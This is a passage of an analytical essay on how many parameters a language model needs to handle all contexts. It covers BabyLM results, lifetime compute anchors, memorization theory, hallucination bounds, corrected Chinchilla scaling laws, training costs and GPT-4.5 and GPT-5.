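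*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best results so far. The GPT-BERT model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, which is close to an individual person's score. Training on ten times as much text improved the score by only five points.

The models do much worse on the constructions that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, which tests these constructions with pairs of sentences. Guessing would score 50%. The model was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children have adult-like grammar by the age of five, after roughly 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the contest hasn't shown whether a learner without inborn knowledge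 of grammar can match a child.

They also object that the comparison favors the models, because a model may train on the same text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The training text also doesn't have to resemble what children hear. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech directed at children, and across the studies they reviewed, using more such speech made no consistent difference.

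Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report little progress that year. In the 100-million-word track, GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored up to 63.0 on the accuracy tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. But a new entry won the smaller track, by 58.3 to 57.3. Some models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On GLUE, a group of tests that involve understanding what sentences mean, all the models scored below both Llama and people.

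Lack of capacity can't be why the GPT-BERT models fall short. They have about 31 million parameters in the smaller track and 120 million in the larger one. Even at two bits per parameter, they could store 62 and 240 million bits, both more than Mollica and Piantadosi's upper estimate for everything a person knows about a language. They fall short because training on so few words doesn't teach them the right things.

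Large models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters, and this ability matters a good deal in unfamiliar situations. Charpentier and colleagues found no reliable sign of it in models trained on child-sized data, and they cite earlier research in which the internal machinery for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The bookish eighty-year-old's two billion words come to about 2.7 billion tokens. So a model trained by ordinary methods may need to read as much as a keen reader does in a lifetime before it can learn from a few examples, as a toddler does when shown a new game. This supports the claim that models need more than human experience, but the need comes from inefficient learning, and a better training method could remove it.

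The contest has also run a small test of LeCun's objection by letting researchers train models on captioned pictures. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no such entry had beaten the organisers' baselines by early 2026. This is weak evidence against him, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for four years of seeing the world, and the format in which the organisers supplied the images may have hurt the models' performance.

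The 2026 contest added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75% on the leaderboard in early May. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, later won that track with a model that scored 11 points above the baseline on the contest's overall score. They used a larger network that processed text letter by letter, and trained it on material that a large language model had summarized and translated. The gain from the larger network fits Gwern's idea, although one entry is not enough to confirm it. The rewritten text makes the result harder to interpret because, although the winning model saw few words, the model that prepared them had presumably been trained on vastly more text than any child encounters.

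### A lifetime of computation

Words and memories are not the only ways to measure a lifetime. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. She took the brain to do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so

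10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

Nobody knows the brain's computing power precisely. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied it for the same foundation, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, which would put the anchor between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers have already trained models with more computation than the anchor's central figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times that figure. By the rule of thumb used earlier for open models, V4-Flash took 2.5 times the figure, Kimi K2 three times and V4-Pro nearly ten times.

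GPT-4's training passed the anchor of a brain's lifetime of computation without bringing about a second industrial revolution, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra had expected this. She gave the anchor little weight among several and allowed for artificial networks learning less efficiently than brains, so the result doesn't refute her forecast. Passing the anchor is also little evidence of how many parameters a model needs, since V4-Flash passed it with 284 billion.

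People and models differ most in how they use computation. By age 32, a person has met about 370 million words in conversation, and their brain has performed nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. V4-Flash's training used about 10¹¹ per word, more than 20,000 times fewer. Most of the brain's work goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, so far fewer of its operations must serve language. But if even a thousandth of them do, a person still uses over twenty times as much computation on each word as the model did in training.

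## What handling every context would demand

People and models both encounter only a tiny fraction of the texts that people could write, however much computation goes into each word. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that a model in public use will face contexts outside any one person's experience, but it will also face many outside its own training data. Whether it needs more parameters to handle them depends on whether it can work out what to do or must already know a particular fact.

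### Counting possible texts

In his 1950 paper, Turing calculated that 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, can be filled in 10^150,000 ways. The number of possible texts grows faster with length, because a language model typically has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, compared with Turing's ten digits. With a vocabulary of that size, there are 10^(5n) possible texts of n tokens. Twenty tokens allow 10^100 texts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Kimi K3's window of a million tokens allows 10^5,000,000.

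Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so a fairer count accounts for how predictable English is. At one bit per letter, the lower of the estimates given earlier for typing, a word with its space carries about six bits. There are then roughly 2^(6n) plausible texts of n words, or 10³⁶ of twenty words. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that a billion people who each write 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Those people would need more than 10²³ years to write every plausible twenty-word text, even if they never repeated one.

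The same count shows how little a longer training text helps with coverage. If no phrase ever recurred, the bookish eighty-year-old's two billion words could include every plausible phrase of up to about five words. DeepSeek V4-Flash's training text, which is 12,000 times as long, could include every plausible phrase of up to about seven words. Everything a billion people write in a decade would raise that limit to eight.

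A program that only stored what usually follows each phrase would therefore fail. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s worked roughly like that, predicting each word from the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". A trigram model can use only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it gets at least half of these cases wrong. It could use more of the preceding words, but the data it would need grow exponentially with the number of words. Modern models keep track of "she" and "he" over thousands of words, so they can't be doing it by storing phrases.

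### Finite rules, unlimited sentences

Linguists' standard explanation for how people manage is that a finite set of rules can cover an unlimited number of sentences. For example, a language could have 100 names, 100 verbs and two rules. One rule makes a sentence from a name, a verb and a name, as in "Ada admires Tom", which gives a million sentences. The other puts a name and "thinks that" in front of any sentence. Each use of it multiplies the number of sentences by 100, so five uses give 10¹⁶. Anybody who knows the words and the two rules can understand all of them, including "Ben thinks that Mia thinks that Ada admires Tom", without having memorized any.

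This means the number of parameters need not grow with the number of contexts. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a speaker's grammar takes up a few hundred bits, and the speaker uses those same bits for every sentence they will ever hear.

The explanation helps a language model only if the model can apply what it knows to new combinations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, call this ability compositional generalization and consider it a major challenge. They find that models trained to imitate correct outputs overfit to the most common combinations in their training data, and that training that rewards correct final answers works better.

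Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested the ability with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on short versions of six tasks, then gave it versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model either read the whole text at once or worked inside a harness, an ordinary program that controls what the model reads. The harness kept the long text in a file, and the model wrote code that cut the text into pieces, gave each piece to a fresh run of the model and combined the answers.

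The bare model often did better than the harness on the short versions during training, but it improved much less on the long ones. With the harness, scores on both rose together. For example, in a task that required labeling many short items, the model trained on texts of 32,000 tokens could handle 256,000 tokens by running the same procedure on more pieces. The harness also carried over best to new subjects, such as from matching documents by writing style to matching mathematics problems.

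So a model of fixed size can handle many new situations by breaking them into familiar ones. But ordinary code outside the model did part of the recombining, and the researchers chose tasks that can be broken up this way. Without such code, models are less reliable. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Opus 5, make substantially more errors when one prompt contains several tasks, even tasks they reliably solve one at a time. The proposed cause is that the models write less reasoning for each task. If so, the extra errors don't come from a lack of storage.

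Recombination also can't supply a missing part. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills in organizing data didn't transfer strongly to a harder task that needed one more operation, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension.

### Skill and particular knowledge

Turing considered what it would take to write down rules for every situation, and his example was a traffic light. A driver should stop at red and go at green, but a fault might make both appear together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, though that decision could cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that rules of conduct for every eventuality appear to be impossible. (He did not accept that this proves people aren't machines.)

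A sensible driver copes with the broken light anyway. She knows what traffic lights are for and can guess that other drivers are confused too, so she slows down and looks. But a visitor can't work out what a flashing green light means by good sense alone, because the rule depends on the place. In Ontario it means that oncoming traffic has a red light, so it is safe to turn left. In British Columbia it means that pedestrians control the signal, and oncoming traffic may well be moving.

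In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts "systematic" if a learned rule can settle them, as in arithmetic, and "arbitrary" if no rule can, as with what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

Arbitrary knowledge also includes the examples in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), such as rare languages and dialects, the holidays and histories of places with little presence online, the procedural rules of lower courts, and events after a model's training ended. A model with fixed parameters can't know about those later events, whatever its size. Most real requests require both arbitrary knowledge and the skill to apply it. A question about Turkish inheritance, for example, requires knowing the statute and applying it to a family that nobody has described before. The model has to store only the civil code,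 not the endless possible families it could apply to.

### How much stays unseen

The particular knowledge needed to answer nearly every question probably can't be reduced to a manageable few thousand facts, because frequencies in language and many other collections roughly follow Zipf's law. Under this law, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i, so the most common item appears twice as often as the second and a thousand times as often as the thousandth. Each rare item accounts for very little of the total, but there are so many that together they make up a good share of it.

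Suppose callers to an advice line ask about 50,000 subjects, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The most common subject then accounts for 8.8% of the calls, and the 25,000 rarest subjects together account for about 6%.

In practice nobody has the full list, but there is a way to estimate how much of it is still to come. The Good–Turing estimate, which Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

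chance that the next item is new ≈ items seen exactly once / all observations.

This works because, if the observations are in random order, the last one is new only if its type appears nowhere else among them. The probability of that is the share of observations whose type appears exactly once. The next observation should be new with about the same probability.

After 50,000 calls to the advice line, about 8,500 subjects will have come up exactly once. Dividing 8,500 by 50,000 gives 17%, so the next call has about a one in six chance of bringing a new subject. After 500,000 calls, the chance falls to about 2% because few new subjects are left.

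Many real lists keep growing because new people, products and laws keep appearing. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections of this kind, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. After Google's search engine had been running for almost twenty years, 15% of its queries were still ones it had never seen before.

### When a model has to memorize

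A subject that a learner has seen only once may be fairly common and likely to come up again, or so rare that nobody will ever ask about it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows that a learner who can't tell these cases apart does best to memorize both.

His setting fits the advice line well. Suppose that each subject belongs to one of ten departments, and that knowing the department for one subject gives no clue about any other. After 50,000 calls, the best possible program sends every known subject to the right place and guesses on the rest. Since 17% of calls are on new subjects and nine guesses in ten are wrong, it misdirects about 15% of calls. Now suppose the program forgets every subject that it has met only once. Feldman's general result gives the cost:

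expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (once-seen examples the program gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of subjects that have come up exactly once, about 0.47/50,000 for this list. The program still guesses right on a tenth of the 8,500 forgotten subjects but gets the other 7,650 wrong, which raises the share of calls it misdirects by about 7 percentage points, to 22%.

Feldman defines memorization by comparing how likely a model is to label an example correctly when it is trained on the full dataset and when it is trained from scratch without that example. If the chance is 90% with the example and 10% without, the model has memorized the label, because it could not have worked the label out from the rest of the data.

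For the advice line, this takes little space. Storing one choice among ten departments takes 3.3 bits, so 8,500 choices take about 28,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes, plus whatever the program needs to recognize the subjects. The result shows that an accurate model must memorize, but not that it must be large.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) comes much closer to a claim about size. One of its tasks is a simplified version of what language models do. Each of many sources has its own random string of d bits. A training example names a source and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. In the test, the model gets another beginning from one of the sources and has to predict the next bit. If the training data included only one example from that source, the model has only that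 example to rely on. Because the test could stop at any point in the string, the model has to store the whole example.

If a million examples are drawn from a million equally common sources, about 37% of them will be the only example from their source. If the strings are 1,000 bits long, those examples average about 500 bits each. A model whose accuracy is close to the best possible must store about 180 million bits, more than a third of its training data. When the strings contain random errors, the model has to store those too, because it can't distinguish them from the correct bits.

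Brown and colleagues prove that the required storage grows in proportion to the number of examples times their length, whatever the training method. The case for very large models requires this kind of result, but the result depends on how much data there is. In another of their tasks, the model has to recognize sources that each have a few fixed features among many random ones. With one example per source, a learner must store nearly everything, because any feature might be fixed. With enough examples, it can find the fixed features and discard the rest, and a vastly smaller model does almost as well. In this task, the model has to be large when data is scarce, even though a small program would be adequate.

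More data wouldn't shrink the model in the random-string task, because it has to predict the details themselves. The same is true of birthdays and of many names, prices and local regulations.

Both results assume that learning one rare case doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues admit that this is a significant simplification for natural language, although they expect a weaker result to hold without it. The assumption is clearly false for grammar, because someone who has learned how English forms questions can form one with a verb they first heard a minute ago. It holds almost perfectly for birthdays. Vocabulary lies in between, since a reader who knows Spanish can guess a good deal of Italian. The theorems therefore apply to language only to the extent that it is arbitrary, which nobody has measured.

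Direct tests of the theory have mostly used images. Feldman and a colleague found that removing memorized examples from the training data made image classifiers significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

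Memory and rules can also work together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare things it has memorized to produce answers it has never seen. A program that stores a thousand birthdays and a rule for comparing dates can determine who is older in any of the 499,500 possible pairs.

### Facts that were never in the data

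Memorizing doesn't help with facts missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala show that a model trained purely to predict text will state falsehoods about such facts at a rate that making it larger cannot reduce to zero.

Their argument concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. The Good–Turing estimate predicts what share of future statements will be ones the model has never seen, and a calibrated model has to give that share of its probability to unseen statements. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. For a person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements, and a model that generates text from these probabilities will produce them.

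Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With N training examples, their bound is

error rate ≥ share seen exactly once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

Suppose that the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays and that 20% of them appear only once. The second term is then 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong. (The original bound would be useless here. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, which for birthdays comes to 82 percentage points.)

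Real models match the theory only loosely. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the strength of each term varied a lot with the model and the data. But deliberately making a model overconfident about well-learned facts reduced its false statements.

A model doesn't have to be calibrated, however, and it doesn't have to answer. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and it could be tiny. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first phase of training. Developers can train a model to abstain in later phases, but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that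 abstains. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one gains one and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself. They prove that any model that produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, and that more data alone can't prevent this. But their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, so their result doesn't cover the contexts that general skill can handle.

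A model that abstains avoids guessing, but the user who needed the birthday still doesn't have it. If the fact is in the training data, a model with more capacity might have memorized it. If it isn't, the user needs a source outside the model.

### Questions without one right answer

All of these results assume that a question has a correct answer, or at least that everyone agrees which answers are acceptable. Turing limited his discussion of what machines can't answer to yes-or-no questions, rather than questions such as "What do you think of Picasso?" People often ask chatbots questions like the one about Picasso.

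El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model completing the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is", where some users want Roger Federer and others want Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. Suppose 40% want Federer, 35% Williams and 25% Nadal. A model that always names Federer satisfies 40% of users, and no model that gives everyone the same name can do better, however large it is. A model that picks names at random in those proportions satisfies only 34.5%, even though its probabilities exactly match how often people write each name.

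"Accurate" can mean predicting what people write, giving the most popular answer, or giving each user the answer that this user accepts. A larger model may well get better at prediction without satisfying more people. To satisfy each user, it needs to know something about them. It could in principle store every user's favorite player in its parameters, but storing a billion users' choices among three players takes about 1.6 billion bits to answer a single question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues already regard a model that can match names to what people write as a major privacy concern. Taking the preference from the conversation, or explaining that people disagree and why, requires far less storage. For example, nobody expects a model to complete "my name is" correctly unless the user has given their name.

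Developers also influence whose answer a model gives. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models adjusted with human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Adding parameters wouldn't correct this lean, because it comes from the people whose judgments the developers used.

### A standard that a finite model could meet

No system can handle "all contexts" if that means answering every possible question correctly. Turing proved that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, such as whether a machine of a certain description will ever answer "yes" to anything. The proof applies even to machines with unlimited storage, so a bigger model would not help. Kalai and colleagues add questions that would take too much computation, such as what an encrypted message says. People can't answer these either, and nobody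 would call a chatbot unsatisfactory for failing to break a good cipher. "All contexts" also can't sensibly mean knowing every particular fact or pleasing every user with the same words.

A usable standard would name a group of users and a period of time. It would require acceptable answers to a stated share of their requests, allow wrong answers to a much smaller share, and let the model admit ignorance or ask for more information for the rest. Without a required share of acceptable answers, a program that always said "I don't know" would pass. Developers would also need separate results for small groups, since a model could satisfy 99% of users while failing every speaker of a rare dialect.

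The amount of particular knowledge needed depends heavily on the share of contexts to be handled. On the advice line, the 5,100 most common subjects cover 80% of calls, but covering 90% takes about 16,000 subjects and covering 99% takes about 44,600. Going from 80% to 99% therefore requires operators to know nearly nine times as many subjects, though they need no more skill in conversation.

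## What larger models have gained in accuracy, and at what cost

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect larger models to give acceptable answers in more of these cases. They write that accuracy has improved with size "without significant diminishing returns so far", citing the results for GPT-3 in 2020. They make an exception for image classification, where larger models don't seem to do much better. Whether returns diminish depends on what counts as a step. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes a similar share of the prediction error that comes from limited size. But each such step adds ten times as many parameters as the last, and if the training text grows in proportion, it takes a hundred times as much computation.

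### The scaling law

Researchers usually measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. For each token of real text, they calculate the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The result is 0 if the probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large amount of text.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

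L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because what people write is partly unpredictable. If opinion on the greatest tennis player splits 40–35–25, as in the earlier example, even a perfect model has an average loss of 1.08 on the name unless it has information about the writer.

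Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 of the models from the colors of the dots in a published chart, and the formula fitted them badly. The DeepMind team had averaged a quantity that they should have summed, so their fitting program stopped too early, and rounding the constants made the fit worse still. The corrected version is

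L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the second term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, whatever the starting size. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that term is 0.032 and the total loss is 1.881. With ten trillion parameters and the same text, the term falls to 0.015 and the total to 1.863, an improvement of less than 1%. Training the smaller model on ten times as much text instead would lower its loss by the same amount for the same training computation, and the smaller model would take far less computation to run.

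These figures are extrapolated far beyond the fitted models, since ten trillion parameters is about 600 times as many as the largest of them had. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, which is more than the gain from the extra parameters. E also depends on the text and the tokens that DeepMind used, so it isn't a constant of human language.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

DeepMind's models suggest that a 1% improvement in loss can accompany a substantial gain in accuracy. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of the size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% against 29.5%. The formula attributes only 0.05 of Gopher's loss to having too few parameters, and 0.13 to having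 too little text.

Such differences can barely change the loss, because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular fact, and a better model gives the right token a 90% chance where the old one gave it 1%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, although anyone who asks about those facts will notice the improvement. So the small gains at the top of the size range may still be worth having, especially for rare contexts.

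A model can also lower its loss in ways nobody wants, such as by predicting spelling mistakes and popular falsehoods more accurately, because people write both. When Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from each model, Chinchilla's were about as toxic as Gopher's. Chinchilla also scored lower than Gopher on college mathematics and formal logic. The evidence supports the premise that larger models predict text better when everything else stays the same, but we can't work out from a formula for the loss how many more requests they answer acceptably.

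### What ten trillion parameters would cost

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. Given ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

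The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants. The faulty constants implied about 70, and correcting them brought the law into line with DeepMind's two other methods, which had given about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes listed for the original models differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives. They refitted the law with the alternative sizes and still got about 20.

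The table applies this ratio to several sizes, including the 10¹³ of the 2022 argument. The last row uses 10¹⁵, the paper's synapse count for the whole brain, to represent a model orders of magnitude larger.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ (100 billion) | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 |
| 10¹² (1 trillion) | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 |
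| 10¹³ (10 trillion) | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.844 |
| 10¹⁵ (1,000 trillion) | 20,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³² | 1.822 |

Going from one trillion to ten trillion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.034, somewhat more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The next hundredfold increase in size lowers it by only 0.022 and requires ten thousand times as much computation.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model with a known estimate. The ten-trillion-parameter model would need 24 times as many, and the model in the last row 240,000 times as many. Epoch AI (2026) also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the amount needed for the first model around mid-2027 and for the second in early 2033.

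Money is a tighter limit. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than computation, because chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If both trends continued, a ten-trillion-parameter model would cost about $6 billion to train, which the richest companies could afford. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters would cost nearly $8 trillion, or about a quarter of what the United States economy produces in a year.

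The trend in computation may not last that long. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening their runs.

Models also use computation for every token they write. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio optimizes nothing else. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. By the corrected formula, this model should have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, even though it took more computation to train, but it needs only about a ninth as much computation to produce each token.

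### The supply of text

People have not written enough text to train the largest of these models. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that the pages in Google's index contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to be useful, but developers can train on the rest several times. After adjusting for quality and repetition, the researchers estimate an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

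A model with 10¹³ parameters would use half of the stock, and one with 10¹⁵ would need fifty times the stock. The billion daily writers in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' calculation would need about 150 years to write that much.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole stock of human text is the right amount for a model of twenty trillion parameters. By the corrected formula, adding more parameters without more text would lower the loss by at most another 0.011, less than half the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. If the formula holds at such sizes, there is far too little human text for a model to make good use of 10¹⁵ parameters.

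Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the stock. Developers could also train on private text, text written by models, or pictures and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that pictures are equivalent to another 300 trillion tokens and video to another 1,350 trillion. These sources could make a model more capable, but they don't all contain the knowledge it may need. Street video, for example, doesn't contain the local court's procedural rules.

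### How mixtures of experts change the sum

The figures in the table are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model needs much less compute because it uses only some of them. Kimi K2 uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token, and a ten-trillion-parameter model with the same design would use 320 billion. Training it on as much text as V4-Pro would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4. That makes Alibaba's plan for models of five to ten trillion parameters look quite feasible.

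The best ratio of text to parameters is also different for these sparse models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that a model about this sparse might need 240 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. On that guess, the ten-trillion-parameter model would train on 77 trillion tokens with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a third of Grok 4's total. The same design with 10¹⁵ parameters would need 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations, 3,000 times Grok 4's total, and nineteen times as much text as the effective stock.

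The saving reduces performance, since a parameter that most tokens never use contributes less than one that every token uses. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which adding experts helped less as models grew, although they warn that the study may have understated the benefit because it trained every model on the same amount of text. A ten-trillion-parameter mixture of experts should therefore perform worse than the dense model in the table.

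A large parameter count doesn't by itself make a model capable of conversation. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the largest model reported by 2023 was Persia, with over 10¹⁴ parameters. That is ten times the supposed human minimum for conversation, but Persia is a recommendation system and can't converse. Nearly all its parameters are entries in a lookup table, and it reads only a few of them at a time.

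### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of its largest models, in February 2025. Its pre-training, the first phase of training, took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, judged GPT-4.5 only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark, and thought that larger models might continue to cost ten times as much for slight gains.

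The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, judges GPT-4.5 more favorably by comparing its improvement with what should have been expected. Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024 range from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of each other, so better training methods probably explain little of the difference between them. Extending their trend to GPT-4.5's computation gives about the score GPT-4.5 achieved, or slightly less. Both assessments can be right, because a modest gain from ten times the computation is roughly what a scaling law predicts.

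Customers also paid for the size. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* compares this with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Meanwhile, smaller models were catching up. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

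GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later training in which a model learns to reason through problems by trial and reward. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training, so they could increase post-training at little extra cost. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

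It is unclear how much of this gain came from reinforcement learning (the trial and reward) and how much from longer reasoning. The tenfold figure covers both, since the training teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI calls the figure rough and says it depends on the benchmark. The figure also measures computation, not size. At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, a tenth of the computation would train a model with about a third of the parameters. The Llama 3 comparison is better evidence about size, because several of those models learned from similar amounts of text. The larger ones performed better, so size helps, but developers had found a way to improve their models that took less computation than enlarging them.

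Models have since improved without rapidly growing training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training computation. But since OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year.

Small models may owe some of their success to large ones. Epoch AI points out that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's training should count as part of the small one's. If it should, good language processing could require building a very large model, even if the public only ever used the smaller one.

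Epoch AI also doubted that post-training could keep replacing pre-training for long. Developers were increasing post-training so fast that it would soon take up much of the budget, and expanding it further would then cost as much as expanding any other part of training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

A model can become more accurate and less reliable at the same time. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But they often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided. They still failed on some easy questions while solving much harder ones, and people checking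 the answers often accepted mistakes.

Suppose users ask an old model 100 questions, and it answers 40 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its successor gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines 5. The successor is more accurate in the usual sense, because it answers a larger share of all the questions correctly. But 63% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 67% for the old model. If a standard for handling all contexts limits the number of wrong answers, the old model could pass and the new one fail.

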